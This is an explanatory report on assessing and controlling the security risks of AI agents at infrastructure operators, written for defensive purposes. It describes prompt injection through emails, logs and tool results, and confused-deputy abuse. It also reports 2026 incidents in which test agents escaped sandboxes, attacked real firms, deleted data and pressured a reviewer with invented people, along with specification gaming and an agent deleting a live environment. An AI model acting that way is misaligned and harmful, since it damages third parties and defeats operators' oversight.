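# Security risk assessment and controls for agentic AI in critical infrastructure

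## What is agentic AI, and where does critical infrastructure use it?

Agentic AI is software, called an agent, that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to plan steps and carry them out through other programs without a person directing each one. While a chatbot produces text for a person to act on, an agent can itself query a database, send an email or change a setting. Organisations that run power grids, waterworks, transport and telephone networks have begun to connect agents to the systems those services depend on. These organisations are the agents' operators, while developers build the models or agents and vendors supply them. The operator's security problem is to work out what damage a mistaken or manipulated step could do, and then to limit it.

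Much of the advice on securing agentic AI in critical infrastructure comes from three voluntary government documents. The earliest is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), or the joint OT guidance. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers machine learning generally, including agents, and states that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, or the joint agentic guidance. It is for organisations in government, infrastructure and industry that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, and it focuses on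 ordinary IT environments. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published the final version of *Securing Agentic AI*, or the Singapore addendum, in June 2026 after a public consultation. It gives system owners in any sector a method for assessing an agent's workflow and a set of practical controls, with examples such as coding assistants and fraud detection. An operator whose agent operates near physical equipment will probably need to read all three together.

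### How an agent works

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the parts of an agent as an LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The LLM only takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest of the work.

That software first assembles a long text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may request, the task, and any notes from memory that seem relevant. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an outside program to do something. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which responds again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The text serves as memory only within one task, so the agent needs a separate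 store to keep information between tasks.

A maintenance work order makes a harmless example. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz (2026), in *Agentic AI In The Water Sector*, describe an agent that looks for leaks in a water network. Customers draw little water at night, so an unexplained flow into one district at 3 a.m. suggests a broken pipe. Suppose the flow data for a district look wrong, and this triggers the agent. A run might go as follows:

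1. The model requests readings from the acoustic sensors in the same district. They agree with the flow data closely enough to pass a threshold that the utility has set.
2. It requests the pipe's material, diameter and age from the utility's map database.
3. It asks the work management system which crews are free and have the right skills.
4. It drafts a provisional work order with the likely location and the parts the crew will need.
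5. It sends the draft to the distribution manager with a request to review and approve it, and stops.

A conventional script could do all of this if every step went as expected. If the map database returns no record for the pipe, a script halts or follows a branch that someone wrote beforehand, whereas the model can produce a new step, such as searching old repair reports for the same street. Utilities want agents for this flexibility, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every sequence of steps an agent will take. CISA adds that LLM engineers usually build in some randomness, so an agent may take different steps for the same leak on two different nights.

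Two features of the loop matter for security. First, the model can reach the map database and the crew schedule only through the surrounding software, which uses an account and permissions that the operator granted. If that account can create drafts but cannot dispatch crews, nothing the model writes will send a crew out. Second, the model receives the developer's instructions and the contents of an old repair report as parts of the same text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which material the agent reads contains text that the model treats as an instruction.

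Agents also vary considerably in how freely they choose their next step, and assessors grade this freedom as an autonomy level. Some can create other agents to handle parts of a task. The leak agent above is a modest example because it only produces a draft.

### Critical infrastructure and its two kinds of computing

Critical infrastructure means the services and assets whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, health or economy. Governments draw up their own lists. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives resources for sectors including energy, water and wastewater, transport, communications, dams, nuclear reactors, healthcare, chemicals and food. NIST points out that private companies own and run many of these services in the US, and that the sectors depend on one another. A long power cut, for example, soon disrupts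 water and telephone services.

Critical infrastructure operators have ordinary office IT for email, accounts, procurement and maintenance planning. They also have operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers.

Controlling the air supply at a wastewater plant is a routine job for OT. *Implementation of Digital Water at HRSD* (Bott, 2026) describes how Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which treats the sewage of 1.9 million people, controls the air it blows into its tanks. A sensor measures ammonia in the water. A controller compares the reading with a target, the set point, and calculates how much dissolved oxygen the tank should have. Further controllers convert that figure into an airflow, and the airflow into a valve position. The calculation is decades-old feedback control and involves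 no language model. One part of the correction is proportional to the present error and another to the error accumulated over time.

Supervisory systems, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sit above the controllers. They collect readings from many controllers, show them on screens and pass on commands from control-room staff. A database called a data historian stores the time-stamped readings. Engineers commonly arrange this equipment in the layers of the Purdue Model, and the joint OT guidance uses those layers to show where different kinds of AI tend to appear.

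| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the joint OT guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | A source of training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot local anomalies |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, control-room screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
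| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Office IT | LLMs and agents for business workflows; analysis of OT and IT data |

Models that predict a number or flag an anomaly are typical of levels 0 to 3. LLMs are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the lower levels. The leak agent fits this pattern because it reads copies of sensor data and writes to a maintenance system in the office network.

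The boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters because the two sides have different priorities. Office information security programmes put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. NIST gives the order for OT as safety, availability, integrity and confidentiality. Safety here means freedom from death, injury, and damage to equipment or the environment. It comes first because the software moves things that are heavy, hot, pressurised or poisonous. Availability comes next because the process usually cannot pause while somebody investigates.

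NIST lists several practical differences between office IT and operational technology (OT). Office staff can restart a misbehaving server, but a restart may be unacceptable in OT, where engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT components last 10 to 15 and whole systems sometimes run for more than 20. Old controllers may lack the memory to run security software, and the vendor usually has to make any software change. A correct command that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. An agent that takes an unpredictable number of steps, each waiting on a model in a distant data centre, is a poor match for such equipment. This is partly why CISA and its partners want close limits on AI that controls OT directly.

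### Where operators use agents

The joint agentic guidance opens by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. Detailed public accounts are scarcer than this suggests, and most come from operators and their vendors, who have an incentive to present the results favourably. These accounts are still useful for seeing what access operators have been willing to grant.

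Agents have the widest access in telecoms. Deutsche Telekom put its RAN Guardian Agent into service on its German mobile network in November 2025 (RAN stands for radio access network, the antennas and related equipment that connect phones). Anne Geelen, writing for the company at the launch, describes a chain of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. One scans online directories and social media for upcoming public events and estimates their size. Another uses monitoring, inventory, performance and coverage data to check whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic. A third responds to any shortfall, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations. The system may therefore read both the open web and internal network data, and change the live network.

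Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports that the system took more than 100 remedial actions at Christmas markets in the first month. During the February carnival season, it monitored about 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites and adjusted the five sites that reached peak load. Deutsche Telekom was then extending it to the Czech Republic and Croatia. The company's figures for time saved differ slightly (from an hour to a few minutes at launch, from hours to about a minute a few months later), and neither announcement mentions an engineer approving changes. For a security assessor, the system's speed matters less than the fact that it takes in text that any member of the public can write and outputs configuration changes. Geelen says the agent automatically verifies what it gathers but does not explain how.

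The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), the state's grid operator, coordinates requests to take power stations and lines out of service. As reliability coordinator for much of the western US, it receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day. In 2025 it piloted an LLM tool for reviewing them. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote at the time, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, that the tool's suggestions would remain advisory and operators would keep the final decision. By mid-2026 the tool was in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026). Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the vendor, and was reporting on a conference panel at which the California ISO presented its results.

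The agents in Khuhro's account can read outage requests, past outages and operating procedures. They produce a nightly report, alerts and answers with citations, and human reviewers decide what happens to each request. The account describes no way for the agents to switch a line or alter a dispatch instruction. The nightly run covers more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, compared with roughly 40 hours of analysts' time for a day's outages, although the two figures may not cover the same work. The agents' advice can still cause harm, but only through a person's decision, such as when a tired reviewer accepts a bad flag or assumes a request is fine because it wasn't flagged.

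In 2025, the French water and waste company Veolia was piloting a system called Talk to My Plant at twelve sites in France, the UK, Taiwan and elsewhere, according to Stock's *The Intelligent Ecosystem*. The system uses models from the French developer Mistral AI. Staff ask questions in ordinary language, and it reads operational data and technical documents to answer them or recommend a step. A stated aim is for it to act autonomously later, under human supervision. Veolia also runs AI that sends instructions to PLCs in wastewater plants, but that AI consists of digital twins (running simulations of a plant), predictive models and deep learning that calculates set points. Reports that "AI runs the plant" often refer to these older kinds of system, so they are not evidence that anyone has put an LLM agent in charge of pumps.

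Vendor announcements go further than current deployments. Deutsche Telekom has announced a successor called MINDR, which would diagnose and repair faults across the whole network. In early 2026, Geelen reported that its first production releases were planned for later that year. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) presents an agent layer that would run the analysis tools in an electricity control room and brief the staff. In the water sector, Dhanasekar and Moskovitz find that most procurement tools do not act on their own. At Hampton Roads, Bott lists LLM applications as candidates for pilots, along with a long-term goal of ending shift work for plant operators. If utilities pursue that goal seriously, they will face more pressure to let agents act unattended.

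### The vocabulary of risk

Assessors use the same terms for all of these systems. CISA follows NIST in treating risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A threat is a person, event or fault that could cause harm, such as an outsider who plants a false instruction in a repair report, or a model that misreads a sensor. Likelihood is the chance that the threat leads to a harmful event within a given period. Impact is the size of the resulting harm, which in OT includes injury, damaged equipment and loss of service to the public as well as lost money or data. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact, such as limiting an account to creating drafts or requiring a manager to approve them. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and a named person at the operator has to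 accept or refuse it.

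## What can go wrong when an agent can act on an operator's systems?

The joint agentic guidance sorts the ways an agent can cause harm into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. A single event can fall under several categories. Prompt injection, a weakness that agents inherit from the language model, can contribute to most of these, so this section begins with how it works.

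### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a program looks up a street name in a maintenance database, it can send the query and the name separately, and the database will then never run the name as a command. A large language model doesn't have this separation. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and calculates what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers insert markers to show where a document begins and ends, and they train models to prioritize the developer's instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the priority is only a tendency learned from examples, so nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in a document from changing what the model does next.

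Better training is only a partial solution because agents often have to act on text they find. A leak-detection agent should follow an instruction for crews to shut a valve before they dig if it appears in a genuine repair procedure, but ignore the same instruction in a forged repair report. The difference is who wrote the instruction and with what authority, which the text alone may not show.

An attacker without an account on the operator's network can manipulate an agent by putting text where the agent will read it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email containing a prompt that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They add that a web search can also bring outside text into the model's context. At an infrastructure operator, possible entry points include supplier invoices, customers' fault reports and, for a system like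 Deutsche Telekom's, public event listings.

System logs are a less obvious entry point. Outsiders can write parts of a log, for example by sending a web server a request that it will log, and an agent that diagnoses faults from logs reads those parts too. In 2025 the security company Tenable found three flaws in Google's Gemini products. According to Tech Edition's *Tenable uncovers critical AI vulnerabilities in Google Gemini*, one of them let an outsider plant log entries that Gemini might follow as commands when a user later asked for help. Google patched all three after Tenable reported them (OECD, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks*, 2025).

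Filters and other defences reduce the risk but don't remove it. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) links a wave of attacks on utilities to attackers' use of AI, so attempts are probably also becoming more likely.

### Privilege: the confused deputy

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent's account allows. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation lets a procurement agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. In response, the agent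 changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have changed or approved directly.

Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges gets to act for them. It works because each system checks the agent's permissions without checking on whose behalf the agent is acting. The payment system, for instance, verifies only that the procurement agent may approve payments. The log then shows an authorised account taking authorised actions, which raises no alarm and later misleads investigators.

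A confused deputy does not require an outside attacker or hidden text. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an update agent has write access to the whole file system so that it can install patches. An employee without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence. The agencies classify this scenario under behaviour, but preventing the agent's account from deleting logs would have avoided the harm.

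Agents usually accumulate excess privileges because broad access is convenient to grant. The agencies mention a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's. In infrastructure, a maintenance agent might run under an old engineering account because that account already worked with the data historian. If the account can also change set points, the agent can too, even though nobody decided to allow it.

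Instead of persuading the agent, an attacker can steal its identity. Agents identify themselves to other software with secret keys or tokens, and anyone who holds an agent's key can act as that agent. Keys are easier to steal and harder to trace when an organisation never changes them or shares one among several agents. Monitoring tools trained on normal activity may miss the intrusion because the attacker is using a familiar account.

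### Design and configuration: permissions that go stale

An operator can choose sensible permissions and still apply them badly. In the guidance's example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and fetches account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without examining its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the stored approvals and makes sensitive account changes that should each have required a fresh check. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then move on to those that handle billing and refunds.

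The underlying fault is that the system checks the agent's permissions at start-up rather than before each action. A start-up check can establish whether the agent may ever change an account, but the operator needs to know whether it may change this account now, for this request. The difference is often small with conventional software, because a program that starts up to do one job keeps doing that job. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so an approval given in the morning may cover an afternoon action that nobody had in mind.

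Poor separation matters more at an infrastructure operator than in the guidance's billing example. An agent connected to both the office network and the site historian creates a link between them. If an operator has restricted traffic between Purdue levels 3 and 4, one agent with too much access can bypass part of that restriction without any change to the firewall.

### Behaviour: harm without an attacker

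Suppose an organisation asks an agent to maximise the uptime of its servers. Security updates require reboots, which reduce uptime, so the agent disables the updates. The guidance uses this example to explain specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The problem arises because the person who set the goal took the updates for granted and left them out of the measure, without any attack or malfunction.

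This sort of failure is hard to notice because uptime rises while the disabled updates leave the servers with a growing number of known weaknesses. It could be even harder to spot in operational technology, where engineers routinely postpone updates until a planned outage, because a disabled update looks much like a postponed one. Similarly, an agent told to reduce the number of open alarms could raise the alarm thresholds instead of repairing the faults.

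Agents may also misread an ambiguous request or combine individually harmless tools in an unforeseen sequence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. If they do, good test results are weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in service than they would be for ordinary software. The strongest public evidence on agents' behaviour comes from the test incidents of 2026, described below.

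### Structure: how one wrong output spreads

Operators often divide a job among several agents, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Imagine that the leak-detection work runs this way:

1. An agent misreads a faulty flow meter and reports a probable burst main in the wrong district.
2. A planning agent receives the report, drops the word "probable" and reserves a crew.
3. A third agent orders parts and drafts a notice telling customers that their supply will stop.
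4. A records agent enters the burst in the map database, where the first agent will find it next month and treat the pipe as unreliable.

Each later agent acted reasonably on the message it received, which was well formed and came from a source it had reason to trust. But the uncertainty in the original reading was lost at the first handover. The database entry also remains after the task ends, so restarting the agents would not remove the error.

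Long chains of agents are fragile because each agent can add an error. If each of five agents is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and none catches another's mistake, about one run in ten will contain an error (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10). Checks between agents would lower that rate, but agents that use the same model are likely to misread the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

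The guidance describes a more severe failure that starts with a small flaw in the coordinating software. The flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and pass unclear subtasks to each other, until the volume of tool calls strains the system. Some calls fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results that other agents accept as true. While the system is degraded, one agent picks a malicious tool from an outside supplier, and the tool's replies contain instructions that compromise a neighbouring agent. No single bug causes the whole failure, which affects availability, integrity and confidentiality in turn.

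Two details of that scenario also apply to much simpler systems. Tools return text to the model, so any tool can be a source of prompt injection. Agents also choose tools partly by their descriptions and pick persuasively described ones more often, which gives an attacker a reason to publish a tool with a persuasive description and a name similar to a legitimate tool's. The surge in tool calls is itself a hazard, especially if the calls reach old equipment with little spare capacity.

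### Accountability: not knowing what happened

After a harmful action, an operator has to find out which component caused it, which can be difficult with agents. One agent may delegate to others or create new ones, each of which sees only part of the task. Logs can be long and largely repetitive, and some tools act outside what the operator monitors. An agent may also take different steps when it is given the same request again.

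The agencies also place accuracy in this category, because an agent often gives no sign of where a statement came from. Developers train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, which does not teach the models to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Even an agent with access to a database may answer from the model's general knowledge. If the leak agent's draft gives a pipe's age as 40 years, the distribution manager needs to know whether the figure came from the map database or is just typical of pipes in such streets.

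Weak accountability prolongs harm and makes a repeat more likely, even though it does not cause the initial harm. A plant manager who cannot tell an attack from a fault does not know whether it is safe to restart, and nobody can fix the component responsible without first identifying it.

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers many of the same risks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer operators to OWASP's work on generative AI for threat modelling. The Top 10 names particular failures, while the five categories describe where risk arises. For example, identity and privilege abuse corresponds to the privilege category, goal hijacking belongs mainly under behaviour, and cascading failures belong under structure. An assessor could use the categories to organise an assessment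 and the Top 10 to check it for gaps.

### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

In the summer of 2026, four leading AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. These tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and the model usually has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Developers run them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agent from all other systems.

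The sandboxes failed for different reasons. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors that left internet access open, whereas an OpenAI agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Google's case resembled Meta's. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the outside evaluation company Irregular ran the test and that internet access was available by mistake. The fictional target also shared its name with a real company. Irregular had worked on Meta's test as well, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's assessment of its models' conduct.

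| Developer | First disclosure or confirmation | What the agents did to outside organisations | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July 2026 | Compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and exploited one other service | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 30 July 2026 | In four incidents, gained access to third parties' systems; one agent copied user data in bulk and deleted records, and another published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed | Anthropic |
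| Meta | 5 August 2026 | Entered one company's systems and made changes to them | Mann; Reuters |
| Google | 18 September 2026 | Entered three companies' systems in May, and stopped after identifying the companies as real | Sabin |

Anthropic's account is the most useful for judging agents' behaviour, partly because the company later revised its conclusion. In July it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the prompts had said there was no internet access and the models appeared to believe that the targets were simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the text to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but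 continued to attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a replica of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the replica was a simulation. It also considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything, and it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. That last finding offers operators only limited reassurance, because the agent that disables security updates also has no goal beyond its task.

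Another of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope for the exercise because its systems were reachable and its name matched. None of the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An operator's agent could make the same assumption about any system its account can reach.

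OpenAI's case involved many agents, running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents began using an internal software package service to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended. Their activity grew until it took the service down on 4 July, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers. The agents' most serious action, the intrusion at Hugging Face, lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

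The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The worst case involved an agent that submitted harmful code to an open-source project and invented fake people to press the reviewer into accepting it, but the reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance.

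AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no sandbox failed. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as it normally did for such tests. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. One agent's misconduct spread to later agents, which found and used the accounts and directions it had left behind. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.

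Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes could have occurred over the summer, though this is a possibility rather than a count. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further incident of similar severity.

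The published accounts name no power, water, transport or telecoms operator as a victim, though several of the companies remain anonymous. In a letter on the Meta incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) warned that the same gaps could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure. A more immediate risk may be the software supply chain, because infrastructure operators also use open-source code and public packages of the kind that agents tampered with or tried to tamper with.

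### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

The developers' incidents all took place in tests. The reported failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is closer to an operator's situation because an agent was doing routine work on a live system. In mid-December 2025, engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make certain changes. It decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. This account comes from The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter.

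AWS confirmed to Reuters in February 2026 that a cost-management feature had an outage in December. In a published reply, Amazon disputes the cause and scale given for the outage. It blames user error, in this case a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

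Amazon's reply does not address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose its action from those the role permitted. Under the joint agentic guidance, the event involves both a privilege risk and a behaviour risk. An operator that recorded it only as user error would correct the role but learn little about what its agent might do with its remaining permissions.

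Amazon employees also told the *Financial Times* about a second outage involving another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A later *Financial Times* article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, includes the narrower statement that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". It is unclear whether the incident disrupted anything inside the company.

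### Has an operator's own agent disrupted an essential service?

Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not appear to contain a confirmed case. AWS supports many essential services, but a tool for viewing cloud costs is not an essential service, and the agents in the summer's incidents belonged to developers and testers.

A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 comes closest, and officials disagreed about AI's part in it. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. It had recently introduced an AI system called SMART, so suspicion first fell on that system. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that officials instead found problems with ageing air traffic control equipment. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash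 (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

Early the following week, several large banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, blamed "super intelligence" for the failures. Senator Mark Warner's office told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched software patches were linked to the bank and NSA outages. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. On this account, AI contributed to the outages, but people approved and installed the patches, and no agent was acting on its own. This account is better supported than Mullin's, which he presented as a belief.

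An absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that agents are safe in this setting. Few operators are publicly known to have given an agent the power to change a live service, and those that have may not disclose minor failures. An operator with poor logs might also be unable to establish that its agent caused an outage.

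## How is the risk assessment carried out?

Before scoring any risk, an operator should ask whether the task needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider every kind of solution for a repetitive task, including reducing or dropping low-value work, because these options may carry less risk than an agent. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out some proposals immediately.

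The leak-detection agent, for example, has an advantage over a script because it can improvise when a step fails, so the operator needs to know how often that happens. Staff could go through last year's suspected leaks and count how many were investigated with the same sequence of checks. If nearly all were, a script could handle the routine cases and pass the rest to a person. A script could also call a language model for a single step, such as extracting an address from a customer's message, and keep everything else fixed. If nobody reads a nightly report, the operator can stop producing it.

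The comparison should also count the risks of the alternatives, since scripts can fail and leaving the work to overstretched staff has its own risks. The operator should keep a written record of the comparison so that, at the end of the assessment, the person deciding whether to accept the agent's remaining risk can compare it with the risk of the best alternative.

### The four steps and what they need

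If the operator still wants an agent, the Singapore addendum provides a method with four steps:

1. Assess the risks of the agent and its workflow.
2. Prioritise them, since no operator can treat every risk at once.
3. Choose and implement controls for the risks that come first.
4. Evaluate the residual risk, and either accept it or reduce it further.

Any security risk assessment follows roughly this order. Most of what the addendum adds for agents is in the first step, where the assessor sets an autonomy level, traces untrusted data through the workflow and lists risks by capability. An operator can therefore add these tasks to its existing assessment process, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. They advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline.

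The assessor first has to collect documents. For industrial control systems, *Building a Resilient World*, by the control-system security industry alliance ISAGCA, lists network drawings, security policies, the company's risk criteria, an equipment inventory, the manufacturers' security manuals and a list of third-party connections. For an agent, the assessor also needs a record of the tools it can request, the account behind each tool, its memory stores, the model version, and every source of text it reads, including who can write to that source. Finding out who can write to each source often takes the most work, because few organisations have had a reason to record who can edit, for example, an old repair report.

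The organisation has to set its risk criteria before scoring starts, or people will be tempted to fit them to the result. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) distinguishes risk appetite, a broad statement of the risk an organisation will take on, from risk tolerance, which makes that statement specific. A water utility's appetite statement might be that no agent may be able to interrupt supply, and one tolerance might be that an agent may cause no more than one wasted crew visit a month.

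### Setting the autonomy level

Autonomy levels run from 0 to 3. The examples below are for a water utility.

| Level | What determines the next step | Example | Can an assessor list every path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing follows the single model call | A model summarises the night shift's log | Yes, there is only one |
| 1 | The developer has fixed the sequence | Software has a model extract the address from a fault report, looks up the pipe and drafts a reply | Yes, there is only one |
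| 2 | The model picks among branches the developer laid out | A model sorts a report as a leak, a water-quality complaint or a billing query, and each type has its own fixed steps | Yes |
| 3 | The model plans, acts, looks at the result and revises | The leak agent searches old repair reports after the map database returns nothing | No |

At level 2, the number of paths is limited because the workflow only moves forward. A workflow with three decision points that offer four, three and two branches has at most 24 paths (4 × 3 × 2). An assessor can list every path, identify its worst possible outcome, and test it.

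A level 3 agent can return to an earlier step and use any tool again. With six tools and a limit of ten calls, it could use the tools in about 73 million different sequences (6 + 6² + … + 6¹⁰). Without a limit on calls, the number of sequences has no upper bound. These counts leave out some of the agent's possible behaviour, because the model also writes the content of each call, and two searches with different wording may return different documents and lead to different next steps.

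The assessor therefore needs a different method for a level 3 agent. A practical one is to assume that any tool may follow any other and look for harmful combinations. With six tools, a small team can discuss all 36 ordered pairs, including each tool followed by itself, in an afternoon. This check may miss harm that takes three or more calls, which is one reason to limit what each tool can do.

An agent's level of autonomy is separate from what it has permission to do. A level 3 agent that can only read documents may be less dangerous than a level 1 workflow that writes to a valve controller. The level mainly shows how confident the assessor can be of having foreseen the agent's behaviour, while the permissions determine how much damage an unforeseen action could do. An operator should also give the whole workflow the level of its most autonomous part, because if a fixed sequence hands one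 step to another company's level 3 agent, nobody can list all the possible paths through that step.

### Tracing untrusted data through the workflow

Taint tracing comes from conventional software security, where programmers track outside input through a program to see whether it can reach a sensitive operation. For an agent, the assessor can do it on paper:

1. Draw the workflow, with every data source, model call, tool and memory store, and an arrow wherever data passes between them.
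2. Mark each source that someone outside the operator's control can write to, such as supplier invoices or public web pages.
3. Follow the arrows and mark everything that receives marked data. If a marked step writes to memory, mark that memory and every later task that reads it.
4. Circle each marked tool call that could change something, send something out or reveal something confidential.
5. At each circle, decide whether to cut the path, restrict what can pass along it, or accept the risk.

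Contractors write many of the old repair reports available to the leak agent, so the assessor marks that archive. Once the agent opens a report, the text can influence every later call in that run. The assessor therefore also marks the draft work order and any note the agent saves about the pipe. A sentence planted in a report could still affect a run months later.

In a conventional program, a function can often remove the taint, for example by rejecting any street name that contains code. No equally reliable function exists for ordinary language. If a model summarises a suspect document, the summary remains suspect, because a hidden instruction may have shaped it. Strict limits on format work better. For example, an agent that reads public event listings could be allowed to pass on only the expected attendance, as a whole number below an agreed maximum. That number cannot carry an instruction,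 but it can still be false, so someone who lists a fake festival could divert network capacity to a place that doesn't need it.

Assessors must also decide how far to trust internal sources. Marking everything as untrusted makes the drawing useless, while trusting all internal data ignores stolen accounts and dishonest employees. One workable compromise is to record whether the writers are the public, suppliers and contractors, or staff, and require stronger checks where the public can reach a powerful tool. Assessors should also mark a shared folder if other agents write to it, because one agent's misconduct can spread to others, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

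### Listing risks by capability

The third addition is to list risks according to what the agent is able to do. This is especially useful at level 3, where an assessor cannot list the paths but can still list the capabilities. A water utility's list might begin like this:

| Capability | What could go wrong | What the assessor needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reads outside text | A planted instruction redirects the agent | Who can write the text, and can they do so anonymously? |
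| Searches internal documents | Confidential network plans end up in an answer | Does the search respect the requesting user's own access? |
| Keeps memory between tasks | A false entry affects later work | Who can inspect and delete entries? |
| Sends messages | Data leaves the company, or customers get a false warning | Which addresses can it reach? |
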